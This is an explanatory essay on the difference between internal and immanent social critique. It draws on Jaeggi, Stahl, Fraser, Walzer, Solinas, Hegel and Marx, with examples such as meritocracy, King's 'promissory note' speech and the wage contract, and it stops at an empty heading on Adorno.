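# Internal Critique and Transformative Immanent Critique of a Society's Norms

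## What are external, internal and immanent critique?

Internal and immanent critics both criticise a society by its own norms. An internal critic points to norms that the society's members already accept and asks them to act accordingly. An immanent critic also starts from norms at work in the society, but argues that following them causes the failures they forbid, so both the norms and the conduct have to change. External critics instead judge a society by a standard they justify without reference to its practices.

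The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi distinguishes internal from immanent critique in roughly this way, and she traces immanent critique back to Hegel and Marx. Since then it has been developed mainly in the Frankfurt School, a Marxist tradition of philosophy and social research that formed in the 1930s around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), immanent critique is common ground for most theorists in that tradition, though they disagree about much else.

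### Norms and practices

A norm is a rule of a group that marks conduct as required, allowed, appropriate or forbidden for certain people in certain situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes examples ranging from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Most people learn many of these rules without deliberate teaching. They then follow them and hold others to them through correction, disapproving looks, gossip and, in harsher cases, ostracism or violence.

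Susen (2022), in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, a study of Jaeggi's work, explains that regular behaviour amounts to following a norm only where there is an expectation that somebody could violate. Most people in a town may go to bed before midnight, for example, but a neighbour who stays up until two has broken no rule. Susen adds that people can always ask for the reasons behind a norm, and that "this is how it has always been done" is a weak answer. This openness to reasons matters for critique because a critic who could not ask why a norm deserves to be kept could do little more than report who had broken it.

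A social practice, such as wage labour, marriage or university admission, is a pattern of shared activity governed by norms. In her *HLA Hart Memorial Lecture 2022*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger defines practices as patterns of learned behaviour that enable members of a group to coordinate in making, distributing or using something they value, with the help of shared meanings. University admission, for example, distributes a limited number of places. Applicants, teachers and admissions officers coordinate through grades, forms and interviews that they all know how to interpret, and norms determine what counts as doing this properly.

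Those norms partly define the activity. An officer who sells a place to the highest bidder has acted dishonestly, but he has also failed at admitting students, because the purpose of admission is to select them on academic grounds. According to Susen, Jaeggi's account centres on the idea that a practice has a purpose, and that its participants judge right and wrong moves within it partly by that purpose. Practices are also connected. Admission depends on schooling and examinations, which in turn depend on the labour market. Jaeggi calls a lasting cluster of connected practices a form of life.

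Criticising a practice differs from criticising a person. Titus Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, gives the example of a friend, John, who arrives late. If John is late because he is careless about time, complaining about it is ordinary personal criticism. It becomes social critique only if his lateness is part of a custom of arriving later than promised, or if some other social practice causes it. Suppose his employer changes everyone's shifts at an hour's notice. Telling John to leave home earlier would then miss the cause, and the critic would have to address the people who take part in the scheduling or can change it.

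Stahl builds this into his definition. Social critique, as he uses the term, evaluates a practice by some standard and aims to convince the relevant people that its failure to meet that standard gives them a reason to change it. Manipulating people does not count as convincing them, even when it works. A critic can measure modern life against the Bible for an audience that does not care what the Bible requires, and Stahl counts this as social critique of a kind. But a critic who wants to persuade needs a standard that her audience can be expected to accept, and the rest of the subject develops from the question of where she can get one.

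### Three kinds of critique

An external critic takes her standard from outside the society she criticizes. According to Rachel Fraser's *The Limits of Immanent Critique* (2023), the critic starts with a principle that strikes her "as having normative authority", meaning that people really ought to follow it, and finds that society falls short of it. One of Fraser's examples is the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are permissible only if they benefit the worst off. The critique is external because the critic's case for the principle does not rest on her audience's agreement or on any feature of their practices, even if they happen to agree with it.

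Internal critique judges people by a standard they already hold. Stahl imagines a state in which most of those who shape foreign policy see themselves as deeply concerned with human rights around the world, while the state's actions show no such concern. Because the officials already accept that human rights matter, an internal critic only has to show that the state's conduct does not match, largely through evidence of what it has done. Heidegren (2013), in *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique*, a survey of the field, distinguishes two situations. The officials may know about the mismatch, in which case the critic exposes hypocrisy, or they may not, in which case she informs them of it. In both situations they will find it hard to respond "So what?", as they might if she had appealed to a principle of her own.

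Stahl defines immanent critique as evaluating both what people do and what they believe about it, by standards that are in some sense internal to their practices, with the aim of changing both. In Jaeggi's more specific version, the critic starts from norms that a practice needs in order to be the practice it is, and shows that participants cannot realise these norms without contradiction. The mismatch between norm and conduct is then a symptom of that contradiction, and removing it requires changing both.

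### Two arguments about meritocracy

Fraser thinks immanent critique has bleak prospects, but she gives one of the clearest illustrations of how it differs from internal critique. She imagines two critics of a society that believes in meritocracy, the ideal that the most talented people should rise to the top.

| | Internal critic | Immanent critic |
|---|---|---|
| Norm at the start | The most talented should rise to the top | Work and talent, rather than birth, should decide how people fare, and unequal outcomes are just if they result from talent |
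| Finding | Birth still counts for more than talent or hard work | Successful people pass advantages to their children, until inherited advantage counts for more than talent |
| Could a society meet the ideal? | Yes, though this one has failed to | No, because any society that adopts the ideal will come to violate it |
| What has to change | The conduct | The conduct and the ideal |

Both critics start from meritocracy and conclude that their society violates it. They could even accept the same statistics on how far parents' income predicts that of their children. They disagree about whether the society could meet the ideal. The internal critic thinks the failure is contingent and that a more determined society could correct it. The immanent critic thinks the failure comes from the structure of the ideal, so a society that pursued it with more determination would still fail.

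Her argument depends on both halves of the ideal. If meritocracy required only that talent count for more than birth, a society might satisfy it by keeping incomes so equal that no parent had much to hand down. But the second half permits unequal outcomes as long as talent produced them, so the winners have something to pass on. Together, the halves produce what Fraser, following Jaeggi, calls a practical contradiction, in which following a practice's norms regularly causes those norms to be violated.

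Fraser says she endorses neither argument, and the second is hard to establish because it holds that a meritocracy will *always* turn into inherited advantage. If good public schools and a steep inheritance tax could permanently keep that advantage in check, the failure would be correctable and the internal critic would be right. Deciding between the two arguments requires evidence about how advantage passes from parents to children, and figures for one generation in one country would not be enough.

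### A note on the labels

Authors draw the line in different places. Antti Kauppinen, in *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique* (2002), sorts criticism by whether its standards are external or internal. According to Heidegren, any appeal to the commitments of the people addressed is internal under this scheme, including commitments they have never put into words. Heidegren himself writes "internal or immanent" as if the words were synonyms, and then has to add Jaeggi's proposal as a further variety. Stahl distinguishes the two words but uses "immanent" more broadly than Jaeggi does. On his definition, bringing out an unacknowledged implication of a community's ideals can count as immanent critique even if the critic finds no contradiction. The English translation of Jaeggi's book uses "immanent criticism" where others use "immanent critique".

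This report follows Jaeggi's usage. In *internal critique*, the critic judges a society's conduct by norms it already accepts, openly or tacitly, and asks only that the two be made consistent. In *immanent critique*, the critic starts from norms at work in a practice, shows that the practice and its norms contradict themselves, and aims to change both. A critic who uncovers an unspoken norm and merely demands obedience to it is therefore doing internal critique, though some authors would call it immanent critique.

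### Why anyone wants a third kind

Immanent critique matters beyond the history of Marxism if, as Stahl argues, external and internal critique each have a serious weakness.

An external critic must justify her standard. If she appeals to moral truths that hold for everyone, she must explain how she came to know them when so many equally confident people have arrived at different ones. Even if she can, she must still explain why people in the middle of a practice should give her principle more weight than the standards they already live by. Critics of Rawls made a version of this complaint, asking why principles that a person would choose in abstraction from any community should matter to people who belong to one. I doubt that the complaint defeats external critique, because a principle can be true even if its audience is unmoved, and a critic who cares only about being right doesn't need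 to persuade anyone. The complaint has force against a critic who also wants to convince people, which is the kind Stahl has in mind.

The opposite problem with internal critique is that it may change too little. Some people act badly in complete accord with their own norms, so an internal critic can find no inconsistency. Even when she does find one, a demand for consistency does not settle whether the norms or the conduct should change. The state in Stahl's example could become consistent either by starting to respect human rights or by ceasing to profess them.

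Immanent critique promises to escape both difficulties. Its standards would come from the society itself, so the critic would need no private line to moral truth, and yet they could reach further than anything the society now professes. Marx had this ambition when he wrote in an 1843 letter of developing new principles for the world out of the world's existing ones. The promise has a price, though. Stahl lists three questions that any theory of immanent critique must answer:

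1. In what sense do the norms exist?
2. How can a critic know what they are?
3. Why should they bind anyone?

An internal critic can deal with the first two fairly easily. Her norms exist because people avow them or hold one another to them, and she can find them in speeches, statutes or ordinary reproaches. Stahl's immanent critic wants to criticise both what people do and what they believe. Her norm cannot simply be a summary of their conduct, because conduct could never fall short of a summary of itself. It also cannot simply be what they say they believe, because that would return her to internal critique. It has to be present in the practice in some other way, and Stahl suggests it might be found in how people react to one another. Members of a subordinate group sometimes repeat the dominant group's low opinion of their way of life when they talk about it, while their reactions to one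 another, for instance in acts of working-class solidarity, follow quite different principles.

Such a norm is harder to know than a professed one. A survey will not reveal it if the participants are unaware of it, and observation alone is not enough, because any stretch of behaviour fits many possible rules. A practice may also contain several conflicting norms, and there may be no reliable method for deciding which of them the critic should use. In a companion article, *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique*, Stahl treats this as an epistemological question, separate from the ontological question of what it is for the norm to exist.

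The remaining question is whether the norm a critic appeals to is justified, because her right to demand anything depends on it. A village may have a norm of avenging every insult, but proving that it does gives nobody a good reason to take revenge. An internal critic can at least reply that her audience already accepts the norm she cites. Jaeggi's immanent critic cannot say this of the new norm she ends with, and she has just argued that the old one is defective. Jaeggi describes her starting point as *justified* norms, and Heidegren asks in what sense norms that nobody can realise without contradiction were ever justified. The best answer he can find for her is that they were justified only in a particular setting.

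## What can a demand for consistency achieve, and where does it stop?

An internal critic asks people to act on norms they already accept, which can require a great deal of them. Krüger (2014), in *Die Normativität der immanenten Kritik*, a review of Jaeggi's *Critique of Forms of Life*, reports Jaeggi's view that internal critics try to restore the principles a community lives by, or to revive what its ideals really mean. She grants that this sometimes brings drastic change.

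### The steps of the argument

Suppose a university promises to select students on academic grounds but quietly favours the children of its donors. An internal critic starts by finding a norm that the people she addresses accept, and a line in the prospectus is weak evidence that they accept it. Fraser says that a principle has practical authority for people who treat the principle itself as a reason to act, but not for those who comply only to escape sanctions or avoid giving offence. If admissions officers reproach colleagues who do favours for donors, the norm probably has practical authority for them. If they repeat the promise only because the university's lawyers wrote it, the critic can embarrass them but can't expect to make them feel guilty.

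She then has to establish what the university does. Admitting one donor's son with poor grades could be one officer's lapse, so she would compare the admission rate of donors' children with that of other applicants who had the same grades.

Next she has to show that the conduct violates the norm. The officers may accept her figures but deny that they reveal a breach. They might say that "academic grounds" includes raising money for laboratories, or that the university only promised to read every application. She then has to argue about what the norm means, which can take more work than the statistics.

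Finally, she demands that the university stop favouring donors' children. Here she assumes that the university should keep its promise and change its conduct, but none of her earlier steps shows this.

The internal critic's main advantage over an external critic is that her audience already cares about the norm. People can find an abstract principle convincing and still not act on it, which *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique* calls the gap between "I know" and "I will". The internal critic also needs no theory of why the norm is right. One medical school admissions officer may believe in academic selection because it is fair to applicants and another because it produces good doctors, but figures showing that their school departs from it should bother both of them.

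### An American case

The standard example is *An American Dilemma* (1944), in which the Swedish social scientist Gunnar Myrdal criticised white Americans for betraying their own basic values, which he called the American Creed. According to *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique*, he thought they could avoid outright hypocrisy only by clinging to rationalisations about racial characteristics. Someone who believes that Black Americans are inferior can profess equality and support segregation without seeing a contradiction. A critic has to refute that belief before such a person will see one.

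Martin Luther King Jr. made a similar argument to about a quarter of a million people at the Lincoln Memorial in August 1963. He said that the founders had signed a "promissory note" when they wrote the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence, guaranteeing every American life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The country had defaulted on the note to its Black citizens, he said, and the marchers had come to cash it. The speech contains all the steps of the argument: King took the norm from the founding documents, described segregation, police brutality and the denial of the vote, called the difference a default, and demanded payment.

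Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following July. It is hard to say how much the argument contributed, because boycotts, sit-ins and pictures of police dogs in Birmingham had also put pressure on politicians. Critics had been able to quote the Declaration against racial oppression since 1776, and most white Americans had lived comfortably with the mismatch. King's appeal gave people who already half agreed with him a reason they found hard to refuse, but it seems to have needed a movement behind it to reach the rest.

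### Dropping the norm

A century earlier, Alexander Stephens had removed the same mismatch by rejecting the principle of equality. Stephens was vice-president of the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that left the Union in 1860 and 1861. In a speech in Savannah in March 1861, he said that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of the founding generation had thought slavery wrong in principle. He said they were mistaken because they had assumed that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

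Stephens had made his society more consistent. Anyone who valued consistency alone would have to call this progress over a slaveholding republic that professed equality. He had also taken away the internal critic's best argument, since she could no longer accuse the Confederacy of betraying a belief in racial equality that it had publicly rejected. Stahl's objection to internal critique concerns this kind of consistent injustice. Few whole societies are that consistent, and a critic in the Confederacy could still have appealed to Christian teaching about loving one's neighbour. But she would have had to find another norm, with no guarantee that one existed.

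Stahl also points out that some practices are better than what their participants say about them. One of Fraser's examples of an ugly norm is that women who have sex before marriage should be punished. If people in a town still professed this norm in church but had punished nobody for a generation, the mismatch would be as real as the one at the university, and a critic who wanted conduct to match the norm would have to call for punishments. Any sensible critic would want the townspeople to give up the norm instead. But she can't learn that from the mismatch, which looks the same whether the norm or the conduct is at fault. *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique* challenges critics on the same point when they always expect reality to change to fit the ideal, since the ideal may have become obsolete.

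### The matching socks

Fraser uses a deliberately silly example to show what goes wrong in the logic. Suppose a man has, for no reason, adopted the standard "never wear matching socks". One morning he absent-mindedly puts on a matching pair and then notices. Does he have any reason to take them off?

Fraser thinks not. What he has is a reason to avoid a certain combination, namely endorsing the standard while violating it. If ◇ means "it is permissible that" and □ means "it is required that", the rule against that combination is:

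(1) ¬◇ (Endorse S ∧ ¬Satisfy S)

He does in fact endorse the standard, so we can add this:

(2) ¬◇ (Endorse S ∧ ¬Satisfy S) ∧ Endorse S

An internal critic would like to conclude that he must wear odd socks:

(3) □ Satisfy S

But (3) does not follow from (2). There are four possible combinations, and the rule forbids only one of them.

| | Odd socks | Matching socks |
|---|---|---|
| He endorses the standard | Permitted | Forbidden |
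| He has dropped the standard | Permitted | Permitted |

The man can leave the forbidden cell either by changing his socks or by keeping them on and dropping the standard. Since the second option is permissible and leaves him in matching socks, (2) can be true while (3) is false.

To reach (3), the critic needs a stronger premise, on which he is required to endorse the standard:

(2′) ¬◇ (Endorse S ∧ ¬Satisfy S) ∧ □ Endorse S

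This rules out the bottom row of the table. The only permissible combination left is the standard with odd socks, and (3) follows.

The critic can't derive (2′) just from the fact that he endorses the standard. Fraser imagines someone who tries to, arguing that he has some reason not to wear matching socks and should keep his standard because he would be less likely to act on that reason if he abandoned it. People could use the same argument to defend any standard they happened to have picked up. He also assumes that the standard already gives him a reason, which is what he had to show.

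The table also applies to the university. The university would be inconsistent if it professed academic selection while favouring donors' children, but it could fix this by admitting the preference in its prospectus. To rule that out, the critic has to explain why the university should keep its promise, perhaps because applicants have spent years preparing, relying on it. That may be an excellent reason, but it rests on what the university owes its applicants, not on consistency. Societies usually have better grounds for their norms than the man has for his socks. It is also disputed whether commitment to a norm can itself give people a reason to follow it.

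In practice, people are often unwilling to give up the norm. An American senator in 1963 could vote against civil rights, but he would have found it very awkward to renounce the Declaration of Independence as Stephens had renounced Jefferson. Internal critique is most effective against such people. Their reluctance explains why they change their conduct, but it doesn't prove that this was the right way to resolve the inconsistency.

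### Two arguments for educating women

An internal critic may have to leave in place the norm that caused the trouble, even when she wins. Fraser illustrates this with two eighteenth-century feminists who demanded that women be educated. On her reading, Mary Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her audience accepted, arguing that educated women make better wives and more sensible mothers. Olympe de Gouges argued that women should be educated because they are men's equals. Fraser calls Wollstonecraft's critique reparative, because it asks society to do better by its existing standards, and de Gouges's transformative, because it asks society to adopt new ones.

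The reparative argument is easier to accept because a legislator who thinks that women belong at home can support schools for girls without changing his mind about anything else. For the same reason, the argument does only a limited amount for women. It offers nothing to a woman who does not want to marry, and it gives girls no claim to any subject that is useless in a household. It may even strengthen the assumption that a woman's education needs to benefit somebody else.

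Fraser's contrast works better between two arguments than between two authors. Wollstonecraft called her book *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, so she was evidently concerned with more than how well women ran their households. De Gouges modelled her declaration of 1791 on the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which the French revolutionaries had adopted two years earlier. She was arguably holding them to their own words, which would make her argument internal after all. That depends on whether equality for women was a new principle in 1791 or followed from the old one, properly understood.

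### Walzer's connected critic

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer considers this kind of reinterpretation the social critic's main task. He thinks social criticism extends the everyday complaints that people with a common morality make to each other. Solinas (2023) explains in *Critica sociale organica* that Walzer's "connected critic" uses standards she shares with the people she addresses and has a bond of feeling and solidarity with them. Walzer contrasts her with critics such as the Frankfurt School philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whom he faults for dismissing what ordinary people wanted as artificially induced needs.

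Walzer, as Stahl reports him, argues that shared standards can support serious criticism even though powerful people had a large part in shaping them. People in power use norms to justify their position, so they have to describe the existing arrangements as more attractive than they are. If a ruler claims to govern for the good of all his subjects, the poorest of them can cite that claim against him. Martin Luther King Jr. did something like this when he read the founders' promise as covering Black Americans, although the Constitution they wrote had protected slavery.

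Jaeggi classes Walzer's method as internal critique. Stahl, who uses "immanent" more broadly, counts it as an interpretive, or "hermeneutic", form of immanent critique. Walzer's own usage doesn't settle the question, because he treats "criticism from within" and "immanent critique" as synonyms, as Solinas notes in *On the forms of immanent critique*.

Whatever we call it, Stahl finds three assumptions in Walzer's version implausible:

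- **The critic can stay connected and still seek radical change.** Walzer allows that her interpretations may transform the community's norms. But if she has to remain attached to the shared framework, Stahl argues, she can have no motive for replacing it, and any radical transformation will be an accident.
- **Everyone accepts a single normative foundation.** This is true of few modern practices. Parents, teachers and donors may all praise merit in university admissions and mean quite different things by it.
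- **There is an agreed account of what the community believes.** People will dispute any such account. Because Walzer goes by the dominant interpretation, Stahl says, he often ends up close to conventionalism, on which a norm requires whatever most people think it requires.

The charge about radical change seems the weakest of these, because people can be deeply attached to a community and still want to rebuild it. The point about dominant interpretations is more damaging. In 1791, most of the men who had proclaimed the rights of man did not think they had given women the vote, and if their reading settled the matter, de Gouges was wrong about what they had promised. According to Krüger, Jaeggi similarly argues that internal critics get caught between rival interpretations, that they are prone to conventionalism and a built-in conservatism, and that in a pluralist society it is hard to say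 who is inside and who is outside.

An interpretive critic could try to show that her reading is better than the dominant one. Stahl considers tests from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who suggests that a new reading is an advance if it expresses the norms more richly, deals better with objections to the practice, or does more to keep the practice working. By such tests, a critic could be right even if most of her community disagreed with her. But the community would need a reason to accept these tests. It might prefer the reading closest to what its ancestors intended, as some American constitutional lawyers do. The critic then needs another standard to choose between the tests.

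According to Stahl, Walzer avoids this regress by treating the critic as justified only if she convinces her audience. On this view, a community can never irrationally reject a valid criticism, but history suggests that communities do so fairly often.

### Solinas's reply

The Italian philosopher Marco Solinas considers many of Jaeggi's objections to Walzer inconsistent. *Immanent Critique of Capitalism as a Form of Life* (Solinas and Testa, 2020) summarises his complaint that they are also one-sided. He thinks she follows a misleading interpretation by Axel Honneth, another Frankfurt School philosopher, and concentrates on how critics can justify their standards, so she neglects the political side of Walzer's proposal, in which criticising from within includes taking a position in social struggles.

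Solinas adds that Honneth and Jaeggi reduce Walzer's method to pointing out where a society's practices are inconsistent with its shared norms. Walzer stressed that interpretation can change the norms themselves, and even wrote of the subversiveness of immanence. If Solinas is right, part of Jaeggi's case targets a narrower view than Walzer held.

Solinas also sees critics differently, as backing one reading of a shared word against others. People fight over what counts as exploitation, what merit means and how to redistribute wealth fairly, and Solinas doubts that a critic can settle such a fight by pointing to an objective contradiction. This fits the American case rather well, since King and many of his opponents revered the same documents and fought over whose reading of them would govern the country.

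Solinas admires Walzer but questions his claim that a good critic must be one of us, asking which "us" he means. In his earlier essay, Solinas warned that a critic with only an "internal compass" could end up defending almost anything in popular culture, including its most reactionary parts. Drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, he argues that the critic should attach herself to subordinate groups in particular and be clear about whom she opposes.

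This deals with part of Stahl's complaint, because a critic who sides with a subordinate group need not defer to the dominant interpretation. But it leaves open why that group's reading is correct and what she should do when subordinate groups disagree. Solinas largely leaves the justification of moral standards to moral philosophy. He makes a good case that Jaeggi underrates Walzer as a guide to political criticism, but her question about justification still needs an answer.

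### How far reinterpretation blurs the line

A better way to tell internal from immanent critique is by what the critic says about the old norm. The amount of change she brings about can't separate them, because a new reading of "all men are created equal" can transform a country, and Jaeggi accepts that internal critique may have drastic results. Someone who argues that the rights of man always included women thinks the norm was sound but misunderstood. She wants people to keep the norm and change their conduct and their understanding of it. On Jaeggi's usage she is an internal critic, however radical the outcome. An immanent critic would have to argue that the norm produces its own violation even when people understand it correctly and follow it, as in the argument that meritocracy turns into inherited advantage.

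Walzer's critic comes closest to transformative immanent critique when she exposes what he calls the "internal tensions and contradictions" of a shared morality. Suppose that a community believes both that all adults are equal and that wives should obey their husbands. A critic who shows that these beliefs conflict is asking the community to change its norms as well as its conduct, without bringing in any norm from outside. Yet the community could remove the conflict by giving up either belief, and neither has been shown to defeat itself in practice. If the critic wants the community to keep equality and give up obedience, she has to explain why it shouldn't do the reverse, which is the same problem the critic at the university faces.

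## How can criticism change the standard it uses?

Showing a community that two of its beliefs conflict does not tell it which one to give up. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought some failures give more guidance. In the Introduction to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he argues that when a way of knowing fails by its own standard, the standard changes too, and the particular failure points to what should come next. Karl Marx adopted part of this idea and applied it to the state and wage labour.

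### Hegel's test

Hegel's book is mainly about knowledge. He goes through a series of ways of knowing, from bare sensation up to philosophy, and asks whether each is what its followers think it is. He can't reject the cruder ones by declaring that science is better, because their followers can declare the opposite, and "one arid assurance is just as valid as another". If he brought in a standard of his own, they would not have to recognise it, and external critics of a society have the same difficulty.

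He answers that people who claim to know something already distinguish the thing as it really is from their knowledge of it. What they take to be real is the standard for what they claim to know. The philosopher can therefore set aside his own standards and watch whether what they claim to know matches what they take to be real.

Hegel's first example, in the chapter after the Introduction, is "sense-certainty", the view that we know things best by simply taking them in, before we describe or classify them. Imagine a man who believes that the particular thing in front of him at this moment is what is real. Asked what "now" is, he answers that now is night. He writes this down, since a truth should lose nothing by being written down. When he reads the note at noon, it is false.

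He may try to repair his knowledge and keep his standard. He could say that he meant what *he* was sensing, but everyone else is an "I" too, and another person can report something different with equal justification. He could stop talking and just point, but the moment he points to is gone before he has finished pointing. Each time he ends up with something general, because "now", "here" and "I" apply to countless moments, places and people.

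Hegel thinks the man can no longer say that the bare particular is real and that he has merely failed to reach it. The bare particular counted as real only for someone who thought that knowing meant taking things in without concepts. When the man gives up that idea of knowing, he also loses his reason for treating its supposed object as the measure of knowledge. He had taken that object for the thing as it really is, but it was the thing as he conceived it, so in examining his knowledge he was also examining the standard he measured it by.

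His next position, which Hegel calls perception, is that the world consists of things with general properties. A grain of salt is white, sharp to the taste and cubical, and knowing it means recognising these properties. This view has its own standard and its own problems, starting with how something with many different properties can be a single thing.

Hegel calls this kind of result a *determinate negation*, in which a specific failure leads to a specific successor that keeps part of what failed. He objects that a sceptic who concludes from the stale note that nobody knows anything has forgotten what failed. The man failed to grasp a particular without using general terms, and the general terms remained. Perception starts from them and keeps the particular as the thing that has the properties. The sceptic has learned nothing he can build on, and can only wait for the next theory and throw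 it "into the same empty abyss".

Stahl points out that this is more than internal critique, because what fails is itself a set of rules for justifying beliefs. If people change those rules in response, they also change the standard they will use next time.

It is less clear that each failure can lead to only one new position. The man with the note could have become a mystic and concluded that particulars are real but beyond words. Hegel admits that the person going through the change does not see why the new object appears, and writes that this happens "behind the back of consciousness". The philosopher adds the insight that the steps form a necessary series, and so does more than watch.

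Karin de Boer argues in *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique* (2012) that Hegel's criterion is neither completely immanent nor completely external. She notes that Hegel never called his method immanent critique, and she traces it to an 1802 essay in which he warned that people will treat a critic's standard as a "foreign court of justice" unless their own philosophy already contains it. But she thinks he regards every standard in the *Phenomenology* as a limited version of reason from the start, and that by reason he means a capacity to overcome fixed oppositions and develop into a system. If she is right, the smaller standards change while the larger standard of reason stays in place, which would explain why the series has a direction.

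Hegel also applied this kind of criticism to social life. According to Ng's *Ideology Critique from Hegel and Marx to Critical Theory* (2015), Hegel was the first to turn from criticising pure reason to criticising reason as it exists in society and history, where conflicts change both people and their world and produce new norms. Stahl says this requires two large assumptions: that social practices are structured like practices of giving reasons, and that each is unified enough for its history to count as progress in justification. Marx came to reject both assumptions.

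### Marx's letter and the Trinity

In September 1843, Marx wrote to his friend Arnold Ruge about a journal they were planning to publish in Paris. He said reformers knew what they were leaving behind, but each had to admit having no precise idea of what ought to happen. Marx saw this as an advantage because it kept them from confronting the world with a finished doctrine, as the French communist Étienne Cabet had done in a book about an ideal community. He thought critics should develop new principles from the world's existing ones and show people what they are already struggling for.

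At this stage Marx still sounded like Hegel. "Reason has always existed, but not always in a rational form," he wrote. He thought that the modern state embodied rational demands and operated as if they had been met, and therefore kept running into conflicts between its ideal purpose and its actual conditions.

Marx's example is a dispute over German parliaments. In an assembly of estates, nobles, townsmen and other ranks each have their own deputies, whereas under a representative system people elect deputies simply as citizens. Marx's critic sides with those who want representation, then argues that their cause raises the larger question of whether human beings or private property should rule. Presumably a liberal who accepts this will find that an elected parliament isn't enough, since property owners can keep much of their power without special seats in it. The party's "victory is also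 its defeat", because the critic forces it to go beyond its own aims.

The rest of the letter is less radical about norms than the parliamentary example, in which the liberals' aim changes because of what they learn in pursuing it. Marx also writes that the world has long dreamed of something it only needs to become conscious of, and that humanity will complete its old work without starting any new work. A critic who helps people complete what they always wanted is doing something close to Walzer's reinterpretation of shared values.

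In the same year, Marx criticized Hegel's theory of the state in *Notes for a Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*. Hegel had hoped that an assembly of estates would mediate between the monarch and civil society, the sphere of work, trade and private interests. Marx compares this to a doctor who tries to settle a quarrel between a husband and wife, until the wife has to mediate between the doctor and her husband, and then the husband between the doctor and his wife. He says Hegel's chief mistake was to see an underlying unity where there was an "essential contradiction". Marx thinks modern people live divided lives, because they are equal as citizens but compete with unequal wealth as private persons. He traces the conflicts inside the legislature to this division.

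He then attacks what he calls vulgar criticism for the opposite mistake. Vulgar critics find contradictions everywhere, for instance between the powers in a constitution, but don't explain them. Earlier critics of religion had dismissed the Trinity in this way by pointing out that one is not three. A true critic, Marx says, would show how the idea of the Trinity arose in the human mind, and would likewise explain where a constitution's contradictions come from and why they are necessary.

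A believer in the Trinity who is told that one is not three can redefine "person" and keep the belief. Explaining where a contradiction comes from lets a critic say what would have to change before it could disappear. Better lawyers could end the conflicts in the legislature if careless drafting caused them, but if they came from the division between citizens and private persons, a new constitution would only move them elsewhere.

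### The wage contract

Marx gives this kind of explanation for wage labour in *Capital Volume One* (1867), and Jaeggi later took his argument as a model. A worker sells an employer his labour-power (his capacity to work) for a certain time. Both are free to refuse and equal before the law, and they exchange things of equal value. Marx sarcastically calls this market "a very Eden of the innate rights of man", but he doesn't think its freedom and equality are fake.

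He thinks the labour market needs them. A worker can sell his labour-power only if it belongs to him, and he has to sell it for a limited period, because selling all of it at once would make him a slave. Marx notes that various countries limited the length of labour contracts for this reason. He also describes peonage in Mexico, where employers gave workers advances to be repaid in labour and the debts passed from parents to children, until whole families were no longer free labourers but in effect the employers' property.

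The workers are also "free" in a grimmer sense, since they have nothing to sell but their labour-power. A man who wants to sell boots needs leather and something to live on until the boots sell. If he has neither, he must sell his labour-power instead. Marx insists that history, not nature, divided people into owners of money and owners of nothing but their capacity to work.

Now suppose that everyone obeys the rules. In Marx's example, it takes six hours of labour to produce what a worker needs for a day, and this is worth three shillings. The employer pays him the full three shillings, has him work for twelve hours, and keeps what the other six produce. He has cheated nobody, but he has acquired authority over the worker, because he can't use someone's capacity to work without telling that person what to do. As the two leave the market, Marx writes, the owner of money strides ahead, and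 the worker follows timidly, like someone who has brought his own hide to market. By the end of the week, the worker has spent his wages on staying alive and has to sell his labour-power again, while the employer has more capital than he started with. Each exchange was free and equal, but together they have left one man dependent on the other and widened the gap in wealth between them.

Marx's arithmetic relies on the theory that the value of goods depends on the labour needed to produce them, which most economists now reject. But his argument about dependence requires only that one side owns the means of production, that the other can't afford to wait, and that hired workers have to follow instructions. These conditions hold much more fully in some cases than in others. A software engineer with savings and three job offers is much less dependent than a nineteenth-century mill hand was.

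An internal critic of this labour market would look for fraud, threats and unpaid wages. She could win every case and the workers would still be dependent, because their dependence does not come from breaches of contract. An immanent critic would argue that the workers' freedom to sell their labour-power itself puts them under someone else's command, and that people therefore need a different idea of freedom, perhaps one that includes some control over how they work.

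A defender of the market can reply that freedom of contract only ever meant that nobody is forced to sign and that the law treats both sides alike, not that people have such control. The market Marx describes meets both conditions. To answer the defender, the critic has to show that the norm always meant more than these two conditions, for example because people value free contracts as a way of running their own lives. Marx explains well how the dependence arises, but he needs this further step to show that it contradicts the freedom he started from.

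### What Marx gave up

Hegel's man with the note had a single view of what was real, and when it failed he knew that his own view had to change. On Stahl's account, Marx thinks social practices lack this unity. He sees them as products of domination, divided between groups with opposing interests, norms and ideas of what they are doing. One group usually passes off its own idea of the practice as an impartial description. A critic therefore can't rely on the prevailing description of a practice, and asks instead whether the practice contains contradictions that its participants can't resolve.

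Marx also gave up Hegel's trust that reason was at work in existing institutions. In his notes on the state, Marx accepts Hegel's description of the modern state as accurate but faults him for presenting this state as the essence of what a state should be.

Stahl thinks Marx lost the most useful part of Hegel's method by making these changes. Marx can show that a practice is contradictory and that people must overcome it somehow, but he can no longer derive what should replace it. For example, people who accept everything Marx says about dependence in the wage contract could respond with strong trade unions, worker-owned firms, a guaranteed income that lets anyone turn down a bad job, or common ownership of factories. An employer could even conclude that workers need more firms competing to hire them, which would mean relying more on the market. Each response removes some of the dependence,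 and the contradiction alone doesn't determine which to choose.

Marx expected capitalism to produce a class, the proletariat, that would know what to do without help from philosophers. Stahl replies that this unified class never existed, and that critics of other practices couldn't count on finding one like it.

Ng offers Marx a better defence. She finds a positive standard in his concept of species-being, which she reads as the human ability to make one's own life an object of thought and will. On this view, an ideology distorts the relation between people's lives and their awareness of those lives, and so turns conditions of freedom into means of repression. This standard would give critics of wage labour some direction, since they could favour arrangements that let workers help decide what they do all day. But its justification now comes from an account of human life in general, and no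 longer from the rules of the labour market. Ng accepts this sort of mixture. She thinks critics can't avoid standing both inside and outside the society they criticise, and shouldn't try to.

### Adorno's broken promise

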